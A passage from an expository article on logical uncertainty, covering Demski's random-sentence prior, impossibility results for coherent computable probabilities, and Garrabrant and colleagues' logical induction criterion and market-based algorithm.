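1. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely than longer ones.
2. Keep it unless it contradicts the sentences already kept.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A theorem never contradicts what is already there, so the process will eventually draw and keep it, which gives it a probability of 1. No program can carry out the second step perfectly, because there is no general test for consistency. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time and raises the limit with each new theory it samples. The search eventually finds every contradiction, so the share of sampled theories that contain a given sentence converges to the right value. This makes the probabilities limit-computable,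 meaning that an algorithm's outputs converge to them, but without any indication of how close they are.

Demski acknowledged that the method does not always become certain of a general law as it sees more true instances. If it starts from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, there is a fixed chance that it will draw "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction" before any sentence that rules this out, so it never becomes fully confident that arithmetic is consistent. The approximation also treats a theorem whose proof it has not found like any other undecided sentence. Demski saw some merit in this, since true instances can then raise the probability of a law long before the program finds a proof. But nothing guarantees that the method will assign a probability of 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of pi.

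Paul Christiano's 2014 report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* began with the observation that any realistic agent is uncertain about the consequences of its own beliefs. Its proposal allowed an agent to ignore implications it had not yet proved, so Garrabrant and colleagues' criticism of such proposals applies to it as much as to Hacking's.

### Seventeen properties to want

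Each of these constructions did something that the others could not, and without an agreed standard nobody could say which was closest to a solution. Researchers therefore listed properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have and looked for connections and conflicts between them. *Logical Induction* collects seventeen of these properties from the literature. This method is useful because people who disagree about what good reasoning is can still agree on a proof that certain properties are incompatible.

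Some requirements concern how the reasoning is done. A program should be able to compute the probabilities and refine them over time, and it should be efficient enough to use. It should also focus on the claims that matter for a decision, a concern Savage raised when he asked how much effort thinking takes.

Four properties replace the old requirement of coherence. The reasoner's beliefs should become coherent in the limit and be approximately coherent before then. For instance, if a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, the probabilities of those two outputs should sum to at most 100% even before anyone can run the program. The reasoner should also have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem, and nobody should be able to make a Dutch book against it in practice.

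A good reasoner should also learn from how often similar claims are true, as Savage suggested, for example by assigning 10% to each possible value of an unknown digit of pi. She should be calibrated. Given enough time, she should predict sequences as well as Ray Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, an uncomputable ideal predictor that combines all programs and favours short ones. Gaifman's condition also requires her to approach certainty in a universal claim as the examples she has confirmed approach all examples.

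Under non-dogmatism, a reasoner should not keep a probability of 0 or 1 on a sentence that has no proof or disproof. One reason is that updating by Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of 0. In a stronger version, if a program can list the axioms of a consistent theory, the reasoner should give a positive probability to all of them being true together, even if there are infinitely many. High confidence in each axiom does not guarantee this. A reasoner that gives each new axiom a 99% chance, given the ones before it, gives the first thousand together a chance of about 0.004% and an infinite list a chance of 0.

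Two more properties concern the reasoner's beliefs about herself. Introspection means she knows that she knows something whenever she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, because it is unclear how many times "knows that she knows" should be repeated. Self-trust means she expects her later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones.

The last two requirements come from kinds of reasoning that people do well but probability theory handles badly. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false may answer that there would be a non-modular elliptic curve, although in standard logic anything follows from a false mathematical claim. A good reasoner should give sensible answers to such questions, and should also be able to use old evidence to support a new theory, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit.

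### A true sentence with a probability of zero

At a workshop in July 2013, Demski and the mathematician Will Sawin found that four of these demands conflict: computable approximation, non-dogmatism, Gaifman's condition and a weak form of coherence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released their paper the following year (*New report*, 2014). The conflict holds even if Gaifman's condition is required only for universal claims whose instances a program can check, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

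A sentence about its own probability shows the conflict. Let P_n(φ) be the probability that a program gives φ on day n, and let P(φ) be the limit. Gödel's technique for self-reference provides a sentence G that is equivalent to "for every positive number ε, P_n(G) is below ε on infinitely many days". The probabilities converge, so G is true exactly when P(G) = 0. Now suppose that G is false:

1. Then there are a day N and a positive ε such that P_n(G) is at least ε on every day after N.
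2. This is a universal claim about days, and a program can check any single day. Every instance therefore has a proof, and by Gaifman's condition the universal claim has a probability of 1.
3. The universal claim implies not-G, so not-G also has a probability of 1, and P(G) = 0.
4. But P_n(G) cannot converge to 0 while staying at or above ε.

So G is true but P(G) = 0, which means the reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. Assuming Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it cannot refute G, so giving G probability 0 violates non-dogmatism. The argument uses only three parts of coherence: theorems get probability 1, a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

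Of the four requirements, Gaifman's condition is the natural one to give up. It requires a program that can check any given number in turn to become certain of universal claims that may never be proved or disproved. The condition sounds more modest for a law about swans, because nobody ever sees all the swans. A reasoner that doesn't satisfy the condition may always have some doubt about the consistency of arithmetic, but that seems much less serious than being certain of a falsehood.

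### Why no program can compute coherent probabilities

Mercier and colleagues prove that only one function satisfies both Gaifman's condition and full coherence over Peano arithmetic, and it gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. An example is the twin prime conjecture, which is that for every n, there is a pair of twin primes above n. If there is such a pair for a particular n, a search finds it and so provides a proof, and that instance of the conjecture has a probability of 1. If there is none, a program can refute any finite list of candidates, so the chance that one of the first k candidates works is 0 for every k. Gaifman's condition, applied to "there is" instead of "for every", then gives the instance a probability of 0. Since every instance has the right value, a second application of the condition gives the right value to the conjecture itself. More complicated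 sentences have more alternations of "for every" and "there is", and each one takes another application.

Such a function is coherent, but no program can compute it or even approach it in the limit. Formulas of arithmetic can describe the outputs of any program and the limits they approach, but Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

Mercier and colleagues show that dropping Gaifman's condition is not enough in the framework of Gaifman and Snir, because "every number" there always refers to the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which already implies the condition. They therefore define coherence through provability in Peano arithmetic, without assuming anything about which numbers there are. Limit-computable probabilities then exist. One can be built by going through all sentences in a fixed order, adding each one to the axioms unless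 the theory so far refutes it, and adding its denial if it does. The result is a complete theory, whose sentences get probability 1 and all others 0. A program can approximate this theory by assuming that there is no refutation until it finds one, and then correcting its choices. Each choice changes only finitely often. Mixing several such theories gives probabilities between 0 and 1, for example with 70% weight on one that starts from "the first ball is white" and 30% on one that starts from its denial.

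Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit to be of little use, and they prove that coherence allows nothing better. Suppose a program could compute the coherent probability of any sentence to any desired accuracy. One could then use it to build a complete theory:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic, and start with no commitments.
2. Suppose that the commitments so far, joined by "and" into one sentence C, have a positive probability. For the next sentence φ on the list, P(C) = P(C and φ) + P(C and not φ), so at least one of the two terms is positive.
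3. Compute both terms more and more accurately until one of them is clearly above 0, and commit to φ or to its denial accordingly.
4. Go on to the next sentence.

The third step always ends. A program may never confirm that a number is exactly 0, but it can recognise a positive number once the margin of error is small enough. For example, if the true value is 0.03, an estimate within 0.01 is enough to show that it is positive. The resulting theory contains every sentence or its negation. It is consistent, because any finite set of its sentences has a positive joint probability and a contradiction has probability 0. It contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0. A program can tell whether any given sentence belongs to the theory by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence.

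J. Barkley Rosser's form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory. Suppose one existed, and let M be the program that answers for it. Self-reference provides a sentence R equivalent to "M answers no to R". If M answers yes, the theory contains R, but Peano arithmetic can prove that M answers yes by tracing the computation, and so it proves that R is false. If M answers no, the theory contains the denial of R, but Peano arithmetic proves R. Either way, the theory is inconsistent.

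Settling for a program that only gives rising lower bounds on each probability does not help. The probabilities of φ and not-φ add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and the program could therefore compute both. The main conclusion was not a surprise in 2026, since *Inductive Coherence* had stated in 2016 that no computable distribution is coherent.

### Standards for beliefs that are still changing

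No fixed, computable set of coherent probabilities therefore exists for the sentences of arithmetic. An answer to the question about pi had to describe a process in which a reasoner revises her probabilities as she computes more. But requiring the process to become coherent in the limit is far too weak. A program could meet that requirement even if it priced the $100 ticket on a digit at $90 for a million years before computing the digit and moving the price to $100 or $0. The standard had to apply to the probabilities along the way. Garrabrant and various colleagues published three attempts in 2016, before *Logical Induction*.

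*Inductive Coherence* requires a reasoner to notice logical patterns before she can prove them. It considers sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, meaning that it prints the nth sentence in a time polynomial in n. Let M_n(φ) be the reasoner's probability for φ on day n. There are three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
2. If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, then M_n(φ_n) converges.
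3. If three such sequences provably have exactly one true sentence in each position n, then M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) goes to 1.

The third condition implies that if every φ_n is a theorem, M_n(φ_n) goes to 1, as one can see by using a contradiction for both ψ_n and χ_n. This holds even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially, so that the reasoner can't have found the nth proof by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues met the three conditions by changing Demski's process to draw random programs instead of random sentences, and to accept or reject everything a program prints as a bundle. A short program that prints an endless list of theorems has a fixed chance of being chosen on each draw. Once the process draws that program, it accepts the whole list, including theorems whose proofs are far too long for the reasoner to have found.

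However, the conditions only concern relations that the axioms settle. They make the prices of the ten tickets on a distant digit of pi add up to about $100, but they don't obviously prevent the ticket on 7 from costing $91 and the other nine from costing $1 each. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this problem using digit number 10^100, and see no reason to expect that their method would give a 7 there a probability of 10%.

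*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a test for methods that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Its example is the number 3↑↑↑3, a tower of powers 3^(3^(3^...)) containing about 7.6 trillion threes. Probably no one will ever know its first digit. But it is a power of 3, and about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, a pattern known as Benford's law. Without further information, the reasonable probability that 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1 is therefore 30.1%. A method passes the Benford test if its probabilities for a sequence of such numbers approach this value.

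A programmer could pass the test by simply writing 30.1% into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues defined a general version. It says when a sequence of sentences counts as random for a reasoner with limited time. Suppose that a short program W selects some of the sentences, within a time limit, and that r is the share of true ones among the first m that it selects. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if, for some constant c and every such program:

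|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

K(W) is the length of the program in bits, so longer programs get a wider margin. This keeps a program from counting as a discovery just because someone tailored it to the sentences that happened to be true. The rest of the formula is roughly how far the frequency of heads would stray from p if a coin landed heads with probability p. The margin shrinks by a factor of about nine as m grows from 10,000 to a million. A method passes the general test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern.

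This is a large step towards an answer, because it explains why 90% is the wrong probability for a digit of pi. If the sevens among far-off digits form an irreducible pattern with a probability of 10%, no quick and simple rule finds a group of these digits in which 7 is persistently more common. Nobody has proved that the sevens form such a pattern, or that the first digits in the Benford test do. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that passes the general test. It searches for a simple class of sentences that contains the new one, and checks that no short program can pick out a part of this class with a clearly different frequency. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use. It is also not designed to obey the laws of probability, even in the limit, so it lacks the guarantee that *Inductive Coherence* provides.

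The third attempt deals with late feedback. A reasoner who predicts the results of huge computations will make many more predictions before she learns those results. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that comparing total errors, the usual way to tell good forecasters from bad ones, does not work in this setting. In its example, forecasters predict one flip of a fair coin once, a second flip ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and see each result only after making all their predictions about that flip. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a squared error of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails.

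If the fourth coin lands heads, the careful forecaster has a total error of about 278 after 1,111 predictions, and the gambler has at most 111. If the fifth then lands tails, the careful forecaster's total rises to about 2,778 and the gambler's to at least 10,000. The lead switches between them forever because each new coin outweighs all the earlier ones combined. A similar problem could arise in mathematics if one unknown fact affects the results of very many computations.

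The solution was to compare two forecasters only on a subset of their predictions, each made after the result of the previous one was known. Each coin then counts once, so the gambler can't stay ahead for good by luck. The resulting algorithm, EvOp, follows the forecaster that does best in its worst comparison with a rival. If some forecaster in its pool makes the best possible predictions on a sequence, and every result eventually comes in, EvOp's predictions approach that forecaster's.

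This guarantee does not apply if the best forecaster available is merely good, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on how long EvOp takes as extremely weak. The main proofs also assume that outcomes come from a random process, so that correct probabilities exist for the forecasters to find. For digits of pi, the difficulty was saying what "correct" means, a question they deliberately avoided. They also did not expect EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its denial to add up to 1. Early in 2016, one method respected logical relations between unproved claims and another learned how often similar claims were true, but *Inductive Coherence* left open how to reconcile the two.

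## September 2016: The logical induction criterion and its algorithm

Within months, Scott Garrabrant found a way to combine the two abilities. MIRI's September 2016 announcement, *New paper*, traces the idea to his attempts to do so after simple algorithms for one had seemed incompatible with simple algorithms for the other. As in the Dutch book argument, the solution treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may buy or sell the $1 tickets, now called shares. Garrabrant and colleagues call the prices a logical inductor if, very roughly, no fast program can earn unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

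Under this standard, a program can make money from either kind of pattern. Suppose the shares on the ten possible values of a far-off digit cost 80 cents in total. A program can buy one of each and gain 20 cents, since exactly one of them is worth $1, and it needs no other information about the digit. Now suppose the ten prices add up to $1, but the share on 7 costs 91 cents and the others 1 cent each, a case that *Inductive Coherence* did not obviously prevent. A program that sells the share on 7 for one digit after another receives 91 cents each time. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, it pays out an average of 10 cents per share. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used a similar market in 2012 for an algorithm that learns by betting on events. Garrabrant and his co-authors extended the idea to every sentence of a formal language.

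### Prices, proofs and worlds

A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence a price, a fraction between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day, and P_n(φ) is the price of φ on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who fills in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column every day. She has to write her beliefs down because the theory must separate what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even", but they have to count if the sentence contains fourteen ones. A reasoner who has noticed the pattern might program a computer to fill in as many of these rows as it can each day.

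Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that adds sentences to a finite list over time and never removes any. D_n is the list on day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture the process as a community of mathematicians who submit computer-checked proofs to an official database. The reasoner sees the list and tries to give high prices to sentences before they appear on it.

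The value of a share before anyone has a proof depends on what could still be true. A world makes every sentence either true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, but it need not make sense in any other way. Like Garber's calculator, the definition treats a sentence such as "1 + 1 = 2", or any sentence that begins with "there is", as a single unit. A world in which a given digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 therefore remains plausible until the deductive process releases something that rules it out. At first there are four ways to make "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" true or false. Three are left once D_n contains "the digit is not both", and only one once it also contains "the digit is an 8".

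Pettigrew's shrinking set of worlds works in much the same way for a single person. Such a weak notion of possibility is useful because a program can apply it, which no program could do for full logical consistency. D_n is finite, so a truth table shows which combinations of true and false D_n still allows for any finite set of sentences.

### Traders

A trader is not a person but a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. A strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into an order to buy and sell shares. It has the form

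T_n = ξ_1 · (φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + ... + ξ_k · (φ_k − P_n(φ_k))

Each bracket is the profit on one share, its value minus its price. The trader buys ξ_i shares of φ_i, or sells shares if ξ_i is negative. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. If a trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture, it pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the whole order costs $2.47.

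The quantities ξ_i can be given by formulas that use past and present prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by a number that is at least 1. For example, a strategy can compare the price of φ with that of "not not φ", which means the same thing. It subtracts the price of φ from the price of "not not φ", in dollars, then buys that many shares of φ and sells the same number of shares of "not not φ". If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60 cents, it buys 0.2 shares for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares for 12 cents. The two holdings cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 4 cents. If the prices are reversed, the same formula produces the opposite trades. It works for any sentence φ.

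Garrabrant and colleagues see an important difference between traders and the experts in earlier methods that combine expert advice. Every expert in those methods has to predict what will happen, whereas a trader can contribute a single piece of logical knowledge, such as the fact that two prices should be equal, without taking a position on anything else.

### When a trader exploits the market

After n days, a trader has a cash balance, which may be negative, and a collection of shares. Its net worth in a world W is that balance plus $1 for every share it owns of a sentence that is true in W, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above.

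For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and it is down that amount in the worlds where the sentence is false, which are still plausible. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained 50 cents for each day of trading, or $5 by day 10 and $500 by day 1,000. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, so it exploits the market.

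A trader can also exploit a market using sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but doesn't settle either sentence. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Until the process releases "φ or ψ", both sentences may be false, and the trader may lose the $5. Afterwards, at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the profit is at least $5. If the prices stay the same and the trader makes the same purchase every day, it exploits the market.

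No share of φ or ψ ever pays out in this example, so the profit is never realized. The reasoner's prices are still wrong, because the probability of "φ or ψ" cannot be higher than the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ. That sum is 50%, but "φ or ψ" is a theorem, so its probability should be 100%.

Many traders make or lose large amounts without exploiting the market:

| Trader | Floor | Ceiling | Exploits the market? |
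|---|---|---|---|
| Buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents | −$4.50 | None | Yes |
| Buys a million shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents on day 1, then stops | −$500,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Buys one share every day, at 50 cents, of a sentence that the theory never settles | None | None | No |

The second row shows that a reasoner can lose any finite amount and still meet the standard.

### The criterion, compared with the Dutch book condition

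A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its nth strategy in time polynomial in n. The definition does not mention the digits of pi, how often similar claims are true, or the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues built in only two of the seventeen properties on their list: a program must be able to compute the prices, and nobody should be able to make a Dutch book against them in practice.

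Their criterion weakens de Finetti's condition in several ways:

| | De Finetti's condition | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bet | Any bookie, however much computation the choice of bets requires | Traders with continuous strategies that a program can write down in polynomial time |
| Which outcomes count | Every logically possible one | Every one that the theorems released so far leave open |
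| What the reasoner must avoid | A single sure loss of any size | Unlimited losses to a trader whose own losses are limited |
| What the condition applies to | One set of probabilities | The whole sequence of daily prices |

The new criterion permits a finite loss, such as the $90 that a bookie with a computer can win on a digit of pi, unless a fast program can keep finding such bets.

The criterion also avoids Eells's objection that Hacking's account could count a person as rational for never thinking. It limits the bookie's computing time instead of knowledge, so the bookie may know something the reasoner has not noticed. If she never notices it, and a fast program can keep using it to make low-risk bets against her, her losses grow without limit.

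The logical induction criterion is stricter than de Finetti's in one respect. Someone who gives away shares in a claim that may be true cannot suffer a Dutch book, because she loses nothing if the claim is false. But a trader that takes one free share every day exploits the market, because its holdings are never worth less than $0 and their possible value grows without limit as long as worlds in which the claim is true remain plausible. A reasoner that meets the criterion therefore cannot keep the price at 0 forever unless the theory refutes the claim.

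### Limits on time

The time limit on traders allows a reasoner to be uncertain, since a trader without one could work out every answer that a computation can give. No computable market for arithmetic could withstand all such traders, because a program with enough time could run the market's code, learn the day's prices before placing its order, and bet on sentences whose truth depends on those prices.

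A polynomial limit gives traders more time every day. On day n, a trader has enough time to compute the nth digit of pi but, as far as anyone knows, not the 10^n-th. The bookie with a computer therefore still has an advantage on nearby digits, and a logical inductor must learn to price those correctly. This is why MIRI illustrates the 10% probability with digits whose positions are given by the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than 10^n.

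The time limit also provides the measure of complexity that Eells lacked, although it applies to the program that finds a pattern rather than to the individual logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues credit part of the inspiration to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty needs computational complexity theory.

Polynomial time is mostly a convenient choice. If one polynomial-time program uses another, the combination usually still runs in polynomial time, which makes proofs easier. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, describes this choice as not crucial to the definition. With a stricter limit, such as a number of steps that grows as n^2, inductors would have to withstand fewer traders. They could be faster but would miss more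 patterns.

### Limits on losses

If the definition required only that a trader have no ceiling, every market would fail the criterion. Suppose the theory never settles a sentence priced at 30 cents. A trader that buys a share every day gains 70 cents a day in worlds where the sentence is true, and a trader that sells a share every day gains 30 cents a day in worlds where it is false. Whatever the prices are, at least one of these traders has no ceiling. The requirement of a floor excludes both, because each loses steadily in the other worlds.

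A trader may also make money on every completed trade and still have no limit on its possible losses. Suppose the price of a sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It gains $2 on the first batch and $20 on the second. But after buying the third batch for $400, it is down $378 in worlds where the sentence is false, and after buying the fourth, it is down $3,778. Such a trader needs unlimited credit, so the criterion does not count its profits as exploitation of the market.

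Prices that swing forever are still a fault, and a more careful trader can exploit them. This trader never holds more than one share, so it gains 20 cents from each swing and is never down by more than 40 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues use a continuous version of it to prove that a logical inductor's prices converge.

### Why strategies must be continuous

A strategy must also be continuous, meaning that a very small change in prices can cause only a very small change in the order. Without this requirement, there may be no safe prices. Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. At 49 cents it buys, gaining 51 cents if the sentence is true, and at 50 cents it sells, gaining 50 cents if the sentence is false. At every price, there is some world in which it gains at least 50 cents. If the sentence is true exactly when its own price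 is below 50 cents, the trader profits on every trade.

The day's prices must take the day's trades into account, but the trades depend on the prices. Requiring trading strategies to be continuous in the price solves this problem. A continuous version of the strategy buys one share at 49 cents or less and sells one at 51 cents or more. In between it buys 100 · (0.5 − p) shares, where p is the price in dollars and a negative number of shares means a sale. At 49.5 cents it buys half a share, and at exactly 50 cents it does nothing. Any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

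Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices. It seems to restrict traders little in practice, because a trader can make the range of prices over which it switches between trades arbitrarily narrow. In several proofs, they first describe an abrupt strategy and then replace it with a continuous approximation.

### MarketMaker: prices that leave nothing to gain

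The main theorem is that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove it by constructing an algorithm from three smaller programs, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker receives a single trading strategy and finds prices at which this strategy can gain almost nothing. As a simple case, take one sentence with price p and two traders. One of them buys 2 · (0.9 − p) shares and so tends to push the price towards 90 cents. The other buys 0.3 − p shares and tends to push it towards 30 cents. Together they buy

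2 · (0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 2.1 − 3p

shares, which is 0 when p = 0.7. At 70 cents, the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4 shares. Their trades cancel, so the two of them together gain nothing whether the sentence is true or false. The price is an average of 90 and 30 cents in which the first counts double, because that trader responds twice as strongly to the price.

If a trader buys one share at every price, no price will stop it from trading, so MarketMaker sets the price to $1. A share is never worth more than $1, so the trader cannot profit in any world. Similarly, MarketMaker sets the price to $0 for a trader that always sells.

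A real strategy may trade in many sentences at once, and the order for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others. With two sentences, the possible prices form a square, with three they form a cube, and so on. The proof uses a rule for adjusting prices:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ that the strategy buys

The rule replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. It therefore maps every point of the cube to a point of the cube, and it is continuous because the strategy is continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every such rule leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, the strategy trades no shares of φ, buys them at $1, or sells them at $0. The same is true of every other sentence, so the strategy cannot gain in any world.

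Brouwer's theorem also requires prices to have fixed upper and lower bounds. Otherwise, a trader that always buys could push a price up forever. A later sketch, *Market Logic I*, lets the market trade in goods other than sentences, but it still has to keep prices bounded so that a fixed point exists.

The theorem shows that suitable prices exist but gives no method for finding them. Applying the rule repeatedly may never reach them. In the example with two traders, the rule moves a price of 50 cents to $1, then to 10 cents, then back to $1, and keeps alternating without ever reaching 70 cents. MarketMaker instead tries every possible list of fractions as prices, one after another. For each list, it checks every way of assigning true or false to the traded sentences. It accepts the first list at which the strategy gains no more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n under any assignment. This limit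 is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on.

Suppose MarketMaker faces the same two traders every day and tries prices of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on, in order of denominator. At a price of 1/2, the traders buy 0.6 shares and can gain 30 cents. That is within the limit for day 1, so MarketMaker sets the price at 50 cents. It is over the limit for day 2, so MarketMaker goes on to 2/3, where the traders can gain about 3 cents. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and the search continues until it reaches 7/10.

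The daily limits add up to less than $1. If MarketMaker sets the prices against one trader every day, that trader can never be worth $1 or more in any world, so it does not exploit the market. MarketMaker does not use the list of theorems, because its limit holds in every world, including the contradictory ones.

### Budgeter: a cap on each trader's losses

The criterion concerns infinitely many traders. Adding up all their strategies and giving MarketMaker the total would not work, because the losses of bad traders could hide the gains of good ones. If one trader gains $1 every day and another loses $1 every day, together they gain nothing, so MarketMaker would accept prices that the first trader exploits.

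Budgeter solves this by giving each trader a fixed budget. Every day, it calculates how much the trader could still lose, in each plausible world, before its budget is gone. If the day's order could lose more than that, Budgeter scales the whole order down. For example, suppose a trader with a $1 budget may already be down 60 cents and wants to buy two shares at 50 cents each. It could lose $1 but has only 40 cents left, so Budgeter reduces the order to 0.8 shares. If the trader's original orders would have used up the budget in some plausible world, Budgeter blocks all its trades on later days.

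This does not hurt a trader that would exploit the market. Such a trader's losses have a limit, and Budgeter never changes the trader's orders if the budget is above that limit.

Budgeter also brings the theorems into the algorithm, since its calculations depend on which worlds are still plausible. Consider the price of "1 + 1 = 2" again, with two traders that count equally. At price p, trader A buys 1 − p shares every day and trader B sells p shares. Their orders cancel at 50 cents, where each trades half a share. Each has a budget of $10, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. Each half share B sold for 25 cents is then worth 50 cents in every plausible world, so B has lost 25 cents on every day of trading. After 40 days B has used up its budget and has to stop. Only A's order remains, and A stops buying only at $1, so the price rises from 50 cents to $1 on day 41, a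 month after the proof.

### TradingFirm: all the traders at once

TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders into one. It first needs a list of them, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program always runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm instead lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, such as 5n^3 steps. On day n it runs the program for that many steps. If the program has printed a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise that trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains every efficiently computable trader and nothing else.

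The firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and adds them up with shrinking weights:

TradingFirm = Σ 2^(−k−b) · (trader k with a budget of b dollars)

The sum runs over all positive integers k and b. The first trader with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/4. The first trader with a budget of $2 and the second with a budget of $1 each have a weight of 1/8. The weights add up to 1, and if every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose $2. Trader k joins on day k, so the firm has only finitely many traders on any day. Each trader has infinitely many possible budgets, but budgets above a certain size don't change its orders, so TradingFirm can combine those copies into a single term. A program can therefore compute the total.

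The complete algorithm repeats two steps every day. TradingFirm computes a trading strategy from the prices of earlier days, and MarketMaker then finds prices at which this strategy gains almost nothing. These prices are the day's probabilities. Any sentence that TradingFirm doesn't trade in that day gets a price of 0.

### Why no trader wins

The proof that no efficiently computable trader can exploit these prices needs only a few steps:

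1. Suppose that some trader does exploit them. It is on the firm's list, say at number 3, and its losses have a limit, say $5.
2. The firm contains a copy of this trader with a budget of $5 and a weight of 2^(−8), or 1/256. Budgeter never changes its orders.
3. All the other copies together lose at most $2. If trader 3 is worth x dollars in some plausible world, the firm is worth at least x/256 − 2 dollars there.
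4. Since x has no ceiling, neither does the worth of the firm.
5. But MarketMaker sets its prices against the firm, which can therefore never be worth $1 or more. This is a contradiction.

The steps leave out what a trader does before it joins the firm, but those few days involve only a finite amount of money. The steps also give an explicit ceiling on a trader's worth. Trader 3 can never be worth $768 or more, because the firm would then be worth at least $1. In general, the ceiling for trader k with losses of less than b dollars is 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 50 with a limit of $10, this is about 3.5 billion billion dollars. Any finite ceiling satisfies the criterion, so the algorithm may do very badly for a very long time against a trader that appears late on the list.

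The construction works for any deductive process. It is a logical inductor for arithmetic if it receives theorems of Peano arithmetic, and for set theory if it receives theorems of set theory. The algorithm has no built-in understanding of either. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, one could number the basic sentences, and the algorithm would then receive only messages such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". The sentences could also describe something outside mathematics, such as the pixels in a webcam image, and the algorithm would then learn to predict patterns in the video.

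### Computable but hopelessly slow

This algorithm is too slow for anyone to use it to price a ticket on a digit of pi. If the firm trades in 30 sentences, MarketMaker has to check about a billion combinations of true and false for each list of prices it tries. Even if it considered only whole cents, there would be more than 10^60 possible lists. The number of sentences also grows as more traders join, and the search has to become more precise every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They do not give a formula for it because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions.

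The algorithm was not designed to be fast. MIRI presents it as a counterpart to Solomonoff's uncomputable method for predicting observations. No such ideal method, computable or not, had existed for claims of logic and mathematics.

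## What the criterion guarantees and where its guarantees are weak

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have two of the seventeen properties on their list, and proved that ten others follow from the logical induction criterion. Most of the proofs show that if a market lacked the property, a fast program could repeatedly bet against the fault at limited risk, so the market would not meet the criterion. Those ten properties therefore hold for every logical inductor, however it is built.

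### Prices settle and become coherent

The price of every sentence converges, because a trader that buys low and sells high would exploit a market whose prices swung forever. Let P_∞(φ) be the limit of φ's price.

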